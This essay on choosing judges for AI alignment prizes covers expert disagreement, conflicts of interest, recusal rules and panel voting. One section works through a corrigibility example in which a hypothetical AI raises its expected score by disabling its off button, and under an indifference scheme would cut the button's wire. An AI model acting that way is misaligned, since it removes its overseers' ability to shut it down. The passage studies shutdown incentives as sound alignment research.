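Judges who cannot check a claim directly have to rely on whether it persuades them. Yudkowsky imagined Open Philanthropy running essay contests about its own mistakes, with a panel that always gave the prize to someone who reassured it that the danger from AI was even smaller than Open Philanthropy thought. He asked how anyone could train an AI on those verdicts and get better opinions than the panel's. People entering a contest also learn from its verdicts. In the real contest of 2023, the winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy's staff. Open Philanthropy had asked for challenges to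 its views, so this is only weak evidence of the failure Yudkowsky described, but an outsider also can't tell from the result whether the panel chose well.

### One theorem, two verdicts

Koen Holtman, who had offered to join the disputed AI Alignment Awards panel, said in the same discussion that the technical problem of corrigibility was mostly solved, even for AGI. He thought the remaining problem was the political one of forcing companies to use the solutions. When another reader asked for evidence, he posted a list of papers, some of them his own. Several contain proofs, and others describe an agent built so that the desired property plainly holds.

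One approach on the list makes an AI indifferent to being switched off. In a simplified version, an AI earns points for fetching coffee, and its operators have a button that shuts it down. For any plan the AI might follow, let *p* be the probability that they press the button, *v* the AI's expected score if they don't, and *s* its expected score if they do. The plan's expected score is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*v*. With *v* = 10, *s* = 2 and *p* = 0.5, the AI can expect 6 points, and it can raise this to 10 by disabling the button.

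Now suppose the designers award a bonus of *v* − *s* whenever someone presses it. The plan is then worth *p*(*s* + *v* − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*v*, which equals *v*. This value doesn't depend on the probability *p*, so the AI gains nothing by preventing or provoking a shutdown.

This AI is corrigible if that means having no incentive to resist its off button. But by the same equation, it has no incentive to protect the button either. It will cut the button's wire if the wire lies across the shortest route to the kitchen and cutting it would raise *v* from 10 to 10.1. A judge who thinks a corrigible AI must keep its off button working has to reject the entry, even if they accept all of its algebra.

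The literature contains a similar objection. In a 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues tried to work out the indifference approach in detail and concluded that their design fell short because the agent had no incentive to preserve its own shutdown behaviour. Holtman argues that they used a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual, meaning a calculation of what would have happened if the button had not been pressed. He says that later papers work the approach out fully.

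Two readers who answered Holtman had other definitions in mind. Simon said the real problem was to make an AI accept correction while it searches for ways to reach a goal. He thought any AI that goes beyond human abilities would have to search like this, so a solution for systems that don't would miss the point. He wrote this before reading the paper Holtman had recommended, and admitted he might be wrong. The other reader had read less than half of one of Holtman's papers and thought the paper would be a big deal if it solved the mathematical version that MIRI had failed to solve. But this reader thought the hard part of alignment is how a training procedure produces a model, and that "mostly solved" was misleading about real systems.

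Neither objection depends on an error in a proof. Holtman thought he might even agree with Yudkowsky that corrigibility runs against goal-directed reasoning, depending on what Yudkowsky meant by the terms. He also observed that if the definition of corrigibility is strict enough to require 100% safety, nobody can ever prove that a corrigible AI exists, because the people who build it and write the proof are fallible.

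Yudkowsky treats MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility as a sign of how hard the problem is. Christiano thinks the failure is weak evidence of difficulty, since MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. Holtman adds that MIRI proved only that one approach did not work.

If Holtman were the judge, a sponsor might pay for a theorem that Simon would reject because it answers an easier question. A mathematician could confirm the proof for both of them without resolving their disagreement. The sponsor should therefore ask each candidate judge, before any entry arrives, what a corrigible AI must do in several concrete cases, including the one with the wire. The answers would at least show which definition each judge would apply.

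### The sponsor as a novice

A sponsor who cannot settle such questions has to decide whom to trust. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. A novice must choose between two people who claim expertise but contradict each other, without relying on their own opinions about the subject. A physicist assessing another physicist, by contrast, can at least start from their own beliefs about physics.

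Goldman distinguishes a strong and a weak sense of "expert". A strong expert has many true beliefs about a field's main questions. Someone who is largely wrong about those questions can still be a weak expert if they thoroughly know the evidence and what others in the field think of it. If either Yudkowsky or Christiano is largely wrong about alignment, he is an expert only in the weak sense, and the sponsor cannot tell which of them it is.

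To choose between experts, a novice can look at their arguments, at how many other experts agree with them, at credentials and other third-party appraisals, at their interests and biases, and at their track records. For an alignment prize, each of these helps the sponsor less than it would in most fields.

**Arguments.** A novice often cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true or support the conclusion. Goldman suggests watching how the experts answer each other. If one answers every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more, although quick, polished answers may only show practice at debating. This test helps a sponsor little with Yudkowsky and Christiano, because each has an answer to the other's main points, and Christiano says that he states most of his disagreements without argument. Disputes about alignment can also reach a deadlock that further debate won't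 break. The entrant tells the judge that nobody can prove the proposal won't work, the judge replies that nobody can prove it will, and neither can supply more detail because the AI in question does not exist.

**Agreement.** Like studies that share an assumption, ten experts on one side are not always better evidence than one. Suppose that X is twice as likely to endorse a method if it works as if it doesn't. X's endorsement then doubles the odds that the method works. If Y endorses it as well, the odds change by a further factor of

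P(Y endorses | X endorses, method works) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, method fails).

If Y is just as likely to follow X whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 1 and so adds no evidence. Ten independent experts as reliable as X would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but X and nine such followers would only double them. Three independent dissenters as reliable as X would outweigh all ten, because together they would change the odds by a factor of eight in the other direction.

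One reader who reviewed the 2022 exchange thought that most people working on alignment held views closer to Christiano's. But a sponsor can't rely on a simple count of supporters because, as Goldman warns, people in one field have very often been influenced by the same expert. Agreement between opponents is more informative. Christiano rejects much of Yudkowsky's case, so when he accepts that people get only one critical try at alignment, he is clearly not just following Yudkowsky.

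A degree shows that established authorities were satisfied with someone's methods and knowledge, which helps only if those authorities know the subject. A machine-learning professorship, the kind of credential that critics of the AI Alignment Awards panel wanted, is evidence of expertise in machine learning but not of good judgment about systems that nobody has built. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, doubts credentials more generally, citing evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' and that experts have much the same biases. That is surely too pessimistic about someone checking a proof, but assessing the conceptual part of an alignment claim does require judgment under uncertainty.

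An outsider can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He considers a bias more serious when a whole field shares it, because the experts who vouch for one another then all have it. In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky alleges such a bias in AI safety, saying that nearly everyone in the field is there to work on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper saying so.

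**Track records** may be the best evidence a novice can get. Goldman's example is a prediction that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it today, but anyone there can check it on the day. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that other people don't. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can also place some trust in people those experts train or recommend.

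Nobody has a record of solving the full alignment problem, so a sponsor has no proven expert with whom to start such a chain. Records on smaller claims are sparse too. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations, but a sponsor still can't tell whose results would have survived a check.

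One later critic of Goldman accepts that his criteria help novices choose between experts, but argues that they cannot defeat a deeper scepticism about relying on what experts say, because using them for that would take genuine expertise. A sponsor who counts experts can have a similar problem, because checking whether ten researchers are independent requires knowing which of their arguments rest on the same assumption, and that may take a good understanding of alignment.

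### Substitutes for a record

Forecasts come closest to the track record that Goldman wants. Christiano argues that if the last twenty years have supported Yudkowsky's way of thinking as much as Yudkowsky believes, it should help him predict the future better than people who think differently. Christiano offered to make competing predictions on any questions Yudkowsky chose. He also named two old predictions that he counts against Yudkowsky. One was that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson, and the other was that real AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry. Neither prediction is about alignment, and two predictions picked by an opponent are a poor sample.

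Before an experiment like Anthropic's, a sponsor could ask candidate judges how likely each training method is to still work on the larger model, or to survive an audit that its inventors have not seen. After a few dozen such questions, the sponsor would know which candidates can tell a robust result from a fragile one on current systems.

Forecasting records cannot settle the main dispute. Yudkowsky expects many problems to arise only once systems are dangerous, so he and Christiano might predict the same results for years and both do well. Christiano complains that this makes Yudkowsky's record impossible to assess. He has a point, but a theory that is hard to test can still be true. A sponsor who picked judges on forecasts alone would be assuming that skill at predicting today's systems carries over to dangerous ones.

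Respect from opponents is a different sort of evidence. In an ideological Turing test, a person states the case for a view they reject, and people who hold that view try to distinguish it from a case made by a real supporter. Christiano does not think Yudkowsky could pass one for the people who disagree with him. A sponsor could use the test without knowing who is right, by asking every candidate judge to state the case for both positions and having each camp mark the answers about its own.

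Passing the test would show that a judge is at least a weak expert in Goldman's sense. It would also make the judge less likely to reject an entry without understanding the assumptions behind it, which is a common failure. A judge who understands both camps might still choose the wrong one. If the camps instead nominated people they respected, without a test, they might choose someone agreeable over someone who would find the flaw in a favourite method.

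### Judges from outside the field

Sponsors could avoid the camps by appointing mathematicians or security engineers. Few of them will have spent years defending a position on alignment, and they have skills the task requires. A mathematician can check proofs, and a security engineer is used to asking how a determined opponent could defeat a system that has passed its tests. Even Yudkowsky thinks the ability to notice lethal problems probably has something to do with this "security mindset". He also concedes that very talented newcomers who are truly interested and have done the reading are more likely than a random person to contribute.

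He argues against relying on people with a reputation for genius because they earned it in fields where results come quickly and clearly. They may not do as well without that feedback, and they probably don't know where the real difficulties in alignment are. Engineers from safety-critical industries would have a similar problem. Commercial aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but Navaie uses this figure only as an analogy, because alignment lacks the failure statistics, well-defined faults and stable conditions that make such a target meaningful.

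Outsiders also have to learn the subject from someone, and if only one camp briefs them, they may repeat its assumptions. Their votes will then add as little as those of Goldman's followers. A mathematician who had heard only Holtman's account of corrigibility would probably check the proof against Holtman's definition and approve it. Both camps should brief the outsiders in writing, so that each can correct the other's account. Even then, the sponsor would do better to ask a mathematician whether the proof is valid, and a security engineer whether the tests could have missed an attack, than to ask either whether alignment is solved.

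## Conflicts of interest and the rules against them

Even an honest judge has a conflict of interest if they have a stake in the verdict. Judges of an alignment claim must decide which results to trust and how far to extrapolate from them. When the evidence supports more than one answer, a judge who wants to be fair can still choose the convenient one.

### What a judge may gain or lose

| Tie | Entries it could favour | Entries it could count against |
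|---|---|---|
| Job at a developer | The employer's, and others that support methods it already uses | A competitor's, or any that make the employer's products look unsafe |
| Shares in a developer | Any that would raise the share price | Any that would raise the company's costs or help a competitor |
| Grants, free computing power or access to models | The donor's | Any that would embarrass the donor |
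| A job the judge recently left | Former colleagues' | Former colleagues', if the judge left in anger |
| A job the judge hopes to get | The future employer's | Those of its critics and competitors |
| Co-authorship with an entrant | The co-author's | Those competing with the co-author's |
| A method of the judge's own | Those that build on it | Those that would replace it |

It is often hard to predict which way a financial interest will bias a judge. Suppose a judge owns shares in developer A, and developer B enters a method. If B would keep the method to itself and use it to win customers, an award would cost the judge money. If B publishes the method and the award reassures regulators, A may benefit too. If the method is expensive and governments then require everyone to use it, A's costs rise. Fellow judges who know only that the judge owns the shares cannot tell which way to correct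 for the bias.

A judge with $2 million in shares of an AI company gains $20,000 if a verdict raises the share price by 1%, which could easily exceed the fee for judging. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of the companies that build the most capable AI, that many "frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier AI companies." They don't say how many, but they worry that excluding all of these experts could leave too few qualified auditors.

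Researchers can also depend on a developer that has never employed them. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a disclosure form covering research funding, free computing power, access to models, past and present affiliations, shares, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models. Access is an important tie in alignment research because anyone who studies unreleased models needs the developer's permission and could lose it.

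A judge can have a conflict of interest through an organisation they belong to. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) studied members who represent the public on US drug advisory committees. These members may be active in advocacy groups that drug companies help to fund, and the government has given less attention to these ties than to the scientists' ties. An alignment judge who works at a non-profit would be in a similar position if an AI developer, or a donor who owns shares in one, funded much of the non-profit's research.

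Other incentives work against developers. The essay *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* responds to an open letter that asked philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to the AI industry. It supports disclosure, but argues that journals are far more likely to publish criticism of AI than praise, so a successful career in the field depends on finding problems. An academic known for showing that alignment methods fail might lose standing if a method succeeded.

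A judge's commitment to a rival method can be as strong a conflict of interest as money. In the eighteenth century, the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne helped to judge John Harrison's clocks for finding longitude, although he favoured a rival method based on the moon. A judge who owns no shares could still lose citations, grants and students if an entry made their own method obsolete.

### Votes on American drug committees

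The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about drugs. Their task resembles an alignment judge's because they assess evidence for the public while a company waits for the answer. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared members' votes with their reported financial interests, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011.

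Members with a financial interest only in the company whose product was under review had odds of voting in its favour 1.49 times those of members with no ties, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 60%. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had odds 4.97 times those of members with no ties, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no detectable difference in voting from members with no ties.

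*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), a summary of Pham-Kanter's research in The Milbank Quarterly, reports that committee members who owned part of the company under review, or gave paid talks for it, tended to vote more favourably if they had no ties to its competitors. Ties to competitors alone did not produce a detectable bias. Two earlier studies had found no statistically significant relationship between ties and votes, but Pham-Kanter had far more data.

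These are correlations, so the ties may not cause the votes. A company probably invites people who already like its products onto its advisory board, and they might vote for it even if it paid them nothing. A prize sponsor can still use the correlation to choose judges, because the tie predicts the vote whatever the cause. But if the tie is only a sign of an existing opinion, resigning from the board or selling the shares won't change how a judge votes.

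A biased vote also changes a verdict only when the rest of the panel is closely divided. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported on research that found little practical effect on the outcome of votes. The two findings are compatible. If ten members of an eleven-person panel that decides by majority each have an independent 50% chance of voting yes, they split evenly about 25% of the time. If a conflict of interest raises the eleventh member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 60%, the panel's chance of a yes verdict rises by only about 2.5 percentage points. On a panel of three, the other two members split half the time, so the same conflict adds 5 points, and a conflict as strong as the advisory-board one would add about 17.

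Conflicts of interest could easily be a bigger problem on an alignment panel than on a drug committee. The panel might have only a few members, and someone who works for one developer and holds its shares has an exclusive tie, the kind that predicted favourable votes on drug committees. The most common tie on those committees was consulting, according to The Milbank Quarterly. Employees usually depend on a company more than consultants do, so the lack of detectable bias against competitors on the drug committees is only mildly reassuring about how a developer's staff would judge a rival's entry. The findings on members with ties to several companies are more encouraging, because they suggest that a researcher with grants from three developers may be a safer judge than one with a single grant.

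### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether changing auditors' ties to the plants they audit changes what they report. Plants there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit by a firm that they choose and pay. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. Even so, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average price that plants reported was below the researchers' estimate of the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that auditors often did not take them all.

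The researchers put all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions into the experiment. According to 3ie, a funder of the study, 233 of them went into the new system and the rest continued as before. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the work with a modest profit.
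- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without announcing its visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. The new system lowered this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the central fund paid them. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

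The result suggests that a sponsor should consider how judges are appointed and paid at least as carefully as whether they seem honest. It does not show which part of the reform mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy by itself improved reports.

When each side in a contest appoints a judge, that judge may favour the side that appointed them. Prize entrants do not normally hire the judges, but a sponsor who does so creates a similar dependence. If a developer funds a prize every year and decides each time which judges to invite back, a judge who enjoys the work has a reason not to embarrass the developer.

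The repeated readings are harder to copy for an alignment prize. A sponsor could have another team rerun a fifth of the judges' experimental tests and pay the judges partly for accuracy. But nobody can test whether a method will work in systems that don't exist yet. Paying judges for agreeing with one another, instead of for accuracy, would reward them for guessing the majority view.

### Coin jars and disclosed motives

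Most organisations begin by asking people to disclose their conflicts. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse. Their experiment, detailed in Cain's dissertation of the same name, involved 147 students. Some estimated how much money was in each of six jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others advised them after examining the jars closely, and knew that each jar held between $10 and $30.

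Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Advisers in one group did too, but advisers in the other two groups earned more if the estimate was too high. Estimators in only one of those two groups saw a note about this incentive, in large type under the advice.

| Average for the group | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, secretly | Adviser gains from high estimates, openly |
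|---|---|---|---|
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Error in the estimator's final answer | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration. Cain suggests that advisers may feel free to exaggerate because the other person has been warned, or may exaggerate more to make up for the distrust they expect. After the warning, estimators moved further from the advice, but by less than $2.50 on average, while the advice had risen by $4. Their errors grew significantly. They also earned less, though the drop fell just short of statistical significance.

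Even advisers with no reason to exaggerate underestimated the value of the jars, which averaged $18.16. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth, and estimators with secretly conflicted advisers did about as well as those with honest ones. Cain and his colleagues repeated the test with house prices, which participants judged more accurately, and again found that disclosure hurt the people it was meant to protect.

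Later experiments by other researchers found that disclosure reduces bias when the audience gets feedback on past advice or can punish bad advisers. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) object that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Many of the advisers gave answers outside a range they knew contained the truth, and their audience could find this out. In medicine, an adviser with a conflict can usually give a plausible reason for the recommendation that benefits them, and may well believe it.

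Alignment judging resembles the medical case. A judge who votes that a method will keep working in more capable systems can always point to supporting evidence, and nobody can prove the opinion insincere. Disclosure might also make a panel's discussions more awkward. Cain and Banker describe studies in which people felt pressure to follow advice after a disclosure because rejecting it would look like distrust. A judge who hears a colleague declare shares in the entrant's company may hesitate to challenge that colleague's argument because the challenge could sound like an accusation.

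Students guessing the value of coins have no professional reputation to lose, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Disclosure also has a more basic limit on a panel, because a judge's vote counts in full even if the public distrusts the judge, whereas someone who receives advice can at least try to discount it.

### From disclosure to central payment

Disclosure is still necessary because a sponsor cannot apply any other rule to a tie it doesn't know about. A disclosure form should ask people to list their ties and let someone else decide whether they matter. The form in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, for example, tells people to report relationships whether or not they believe these affected the work.

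*Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006) reports that two US research agencies required disclosure of $10,000 in yearly income or 5% of a company's equity. A sponsor should set the equity threshold in dollars instead, because a 4% stake in a developer worth $100 billion would be worth $4 billion and still fall below 5%.

Disclosure also works better when someone uses it to check for a particular bias. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends more security testing, and three of its authors work for a company that sells such testing to AI developers. RAND, the research institute that reviewed the report, gave the full disclosure statement to reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome. It asked them whether the methods could have favoured the authors' companies and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.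 A prize sponsor could likewise give each judge's disclosures to an outside reader who checks the written reasons for the verdict.

**Recusal** removes a judge from a case. The US law on federal agency prizes, in Title 15 of the United States Code, bars judges who have "personal or financial interests in" any registered participant, or who are employees, officers, directors or agents of one. It also bars anyone with a family or financial relationship with an individual participant. Guidelines from the US health department (HHS) apply these bans to all judges under the law, including those who are not government employees.

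The American conflict rule covers only a judge's ties to registered entrants. A judge who owns shares in developer A could therefore assess developer B's entry if A had not entered, even though the verdict might greatly affect A. The EU's AI Act is broader, because it requires the experts on its scientific panel to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. This closes the gap in the American rule but excludes many more people.

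Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose terms written specifically for claims about AI safety. NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference, and their panel of five to seven members would examine confidential evidence for papers submitted to it. A member would have to step aside because of any of these ties:

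- co-authorship within the past five years
- a funding relationship with the submitting organisation, current or within the past 24 months
- "equity holdings exceeding standard index exposure", meaning more than someone would own through an ordinary index fund
- an immediate family member who works at the submitting organisation.

Members would declare their conflicts in writing at the start of each cycle and again when they receive a submission. The panel's published statement would name those who stepped aside.

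These terms cover co-authorship, which the American statute omits, but they don't cover a rival method or a job the judge hopes to get. The membership rules also leave a gap, because researchers from an independent testing organisation could join as long as no single developer provides most of its funding. An organisation that received 30% of its budget from each of three developers would qualify, even though 90% of its money came from the industry. Judging by the drug committees, such an organisation might not favour any one of the three, but it could still favour developers in general.

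Blind review complicates recusal. Vishwarupe and colleagues want panel members to see the evidence without the authors' names, so members cannot always recognise their own conflicts. The institution hosting the review would know the authors' names and could check them against members' declarations before sending anything out.

Some contests exclude the entrant instead of the judge. The rules of an FTC contest bar anyone who employs a judge or owns a company that does. The alignment prizes held so far have mostly excluded entrants close to the organisers. This is convenient for a small award, but if an entrant for a prize for solving alignment once hired one of the judges, the organisers should replace the judge, which does much less harm than turning away a working solution.

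**Cooling-off periods** bar people from judging for a fixed time after a job or grant ends. Vishwarupe and colleagues would require academics on their panel to have had no funding from a leading developer for 24 months. A long wait weakens loyalties and makes some of the judge's knowledge out of date, particularly about unreleased systems.

Brundage and colleagues would require cooling-off periods both before and after the work. The period after judging addresses the conflict of a judge who hopes to work for an entrant, which no disclosure form can reliably detect. If judges agree not to work for an entrant for two years after the verdict, an entrant cannot easily reward them with a job. Brundage and colleagues suggest that experts whom a long cooling-off period would exclude could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no recent connection to the company. They admit that the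 lead auditor might be in charge in name only while someone else does the real work, and think that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings could help.

**Divestment** means giving up the financial interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and disclose indirect conflicts, such as a fund that owns the company's shares. Everyone else on the audit may keep their equity but must disclose it. The paper notes that many leading developers are still private, so former employees may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. A prize sponsor could ask judges in this position to pledge to charity any increase in the shares' value from their appointment until some time after the verdict. They would still own the shares but would not profit from the verdict's effect on the price.

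Divestment can be expensive for the judge without satisfying anyone else, as Collin Burns's few days in government suggest.

A **waiver** lets someone with a known conflict take part because the panel needs that person. According to the 2006 article on guideline development, the FDA regularly granted waivers when a financial interest was unlikely to affect the person's integrity, or when the "need for the employee's services outweighs the potential conflicts of interest". A prize might need a waiver if almost everyone who understands a technique works for the developer that invented it. The sponsor may be tempted to use waivers whenever recruitment becomes difficult, so it should publish the reason for each one before the panel votes and limit the waiver to the question that requires the person's knowledge. Brundage and colleagues similarly say that anyone who departs from the normal safeguards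 should justify it and disclose it prominently.

**Random assignment and central payment** follow the Gujarat model. A sponsor could approve a pool of judges in advance, wait until entries close, and draw a panel by lot from those without a conflict. Entrants would find it harder to write for a particular judge, and the sponsor could not pick a panel to suit the entry it liked. A separate fund would pay each judge a fixed fee whatever the verdict.

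A fixed fee does not make judges independent if they depend on being hired again, and Brundage and colleagues warn of the same problem with auditors. In other industries, regulators often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of advanced AI could stay under these limits, because there are so few companies to audit. An alignment prize could let each judge serve only once, which removes the hope of reappointment but uses up qualified people quickly. Choosing judges by lottery would not remove a bias that the whole pool shares.

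### Why conflicts and opinions need different rules

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, distinguish between having a stake in a question and having a view on it. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, their chapter on the FDA's advisory committees, treats financial conflicts and "intellectual bias" as separate concerns. The Academies generally exclude people with a conflict of interest from their own committees unless the conflict is unavoidable and made public. They do not exclude people for having a point of view, but try to balance the views on the committee.

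It makes sense to treat settled views differently from shareholdings because excluding everyone with a settled view would remove most of the people who know the subject best. Excluding a shareholder removes one person's knowledge, but someone without shares can make the same arguments.

Balancing a panel also works better for opinions than for financial interests. Judges with opposing views have reason to look for weak points in each other's arguments. Employees of three competing developers may disagree about whose entry should win, but all three companies could benefit if governments came to believe that someone had solved alignment. Putting these employees on the panel together would offset their rivalries but not this shared interest.

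Title 15 combines the two approaches by banning certain ties and requiring agencies to write guidelines that keep judges "fairly balanced" and make them work transparently. It does not specify which differences to balance, so the sponsor of an alignment prize would have to decide to include differences between the camps.

A judge who has developed an alignment method has a stake in its success as well as an opinion about it. The judge should step aside from any entry that would replace that method, because they have a good deal to lose. A judge who has only criticised the assumptions behind an entry has an intellectual commitment, which the sponsor can balance by appointing someone who accepts those assumptions. If every critic had to step aside, only an entry's supporters would be left to judge it.

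### An invented pool of sixty candidates

Suppose a sponsor finds 60 people competent to judge an alignment claim (all numbers here are invented). Thirty work for developers, 12 more hold shares in one or left one recently, and another 8 have written papers with entrants. If the sponsor excludes everyone with these ties, 10 candidates are left.

Suppose that 21 of the 60 think alignment needs a new science, while the other 39 expect ordinary research to solve it. Developers mostly hire people from the larger group, so the exclusions mostly affect that group.

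| Group | Candidates | Expect to need a new science | Expect ordinary research to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for a developer | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Hold shares or left recently | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Have written with an entrant | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| None of these ties | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 21 | 39 |

The new-science camp has 35% of the competent candidates but 70% of the ten without a tie. If the sponsor draws five judges at random from those ten, that camp has a majority on the panel 11 times out of 12. An entrant from the other camp could reasonably say that the conflict rules had decided the case, even though nobody intended this and no judge has financial ties.

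The sponsor therefore has to relax a rule. Letting the 30 employees vote would bring back the most expertise, but also the strongest ties. Pham-Kanter described this trade-off to Relias Media, saying that "not all ties are alike" and that simply counting them would lose good people along with the bad.

The smallest change is to readmit the eight co-authors and have them step aside only from entries by people they have written with. If there are 20 entries and each co-author has a connection to one, each can still judge the other 19. The pool grows from 10 to 18, of whom 10 expect to need a new science and 8 do not. In a random panel of five, those who expect to need a new science would then be the majority about 62% of the time.

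Having judges step aside from a co-author's entry works well if the sponsor pays for every entry that meets a fixed standard. If only one entry can win, a judge can still help a co-author by voting against the competing entries, so the judge should also stay out of any comparison between those entries and the co-author's.

The sponsor could next recruit from the 12 shareholders and recent leavers. Shareholders who can sell their shares or give up any gains might join at once, and the leavers could join when their cooling-off period ends. A sponsor that starts recruiting two years before it expects a serious entry would lose very few of them.

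Developer employees can still contribute without voting. Vishwarupe and colleagues would admit industry researchers as "non-voting consultants" when no voting member has the necessary expertise, and would record their contributions. The panel could then draw on the knowledge of all 30 at less risk than if they had votes, but some risk remains. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Seeing the figure shifted their answers towards it, and warning them that its source wanted to mislead them made no significant difference. Judges should therefore write down their own assessment before they hear from an employee, and explain any later change.

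With 18 voting candidates, the sponsor can appoint three judges from each camp instead of relying on chance, and still have seven reserves from one camp and five from the other. With the original 10, it could also appoint three from each, but the ordinary-research camp would have no reserves, so its first recusal would leave it outnumbered.

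## Appointing an expert panel and setting its voting rule

A sponsor with a pool of qualified candidates must choose a panel from it and decide how many votes an award requires. The best evidence comes from arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute hire private judges, called arbitrators, and agree to accept their ruling. The comparison is imperfect because the two parties to an arbitration can each name a judge or reject one, while a prize may have hundreds of entrants. The deepest disagreement over a prize is also often between camps, which have no official representatives.

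### Choice by the sponsor, or seats for each camp

The simplest procedure is for the sponsor to invite whomever it wants, as the sponsors or organisers of nearly all alignment prizes have done. This is quick, and the sponsor can choose judges with the skills that the expected entries require. But the sponsor's own opinion about alignment then affects the verdict through the choice of judges, even if the sponsor never comments on an entry. A sponsor that expects ordinary research to solve alignment, for example, will probably be more impressed by researchers who agree. If the sponsor chooses judges after the entries are in, it can also guess how each candidate would vote on the entry it likes best.

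A sponsor can limit its own influence by giving each camp a fixed number of seats. If two camps have three judges each and an award needs four votes, every award needs at least one vote from each camp. But someone has to decide what the camps are. In the invented pool of sixty candidates, the camps differed over whether alignment needs a new science. A sponsor could just as easily divide the candidates by how much they trust results on today's models, which would put some of them in the other camp.

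The number of seats each camp gets is open to dispute too. An equal split would give half the votes to a camp with 35% of the competent candidates, while a proportional split would leave that camp in a permanent minority. A judge who holds a camp's seat may also feel obliged to vote as the camp expects.

### A judge named by each side

According to *Blind Appointments in Arbitration*, in a typical tribunal each party appoints one arbitrator and an independent authority appoints the chair. In a prize, each camp could name a judge and an outside body could appoint the chair. The sponsor would not have to decide who speaks for a camp, and each camp would have a judge it trusts on the panel. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, cites a survey in which 79% of respondents felt that appointing an arbitrator gives a party more confidence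 in the process.

When each side names its own judges, each has a reason to choose partisans. One arbitrator whom Rogers cites compares the choice to a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides could pick impartial judges but neither wants to be the only one that does. Rogers gives the example of the commission that settled the Alaskan boundary, to which the United States and Britain each appointed three members. The American members included the serving Secretary of War and a former senator who had publicly endorsed the American position. President Theodore Roosevelt apparently wrote to them about the outcome he wanted.

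A judge named by one side may favour it for two reasons. The side may have chosen someone who already agreed with it (a selection effect), or being appointed may make the judge lean towards that side (an affiliation effect). The two effects are hard to separate in past cases because parties do not appoint arbitrators at random.

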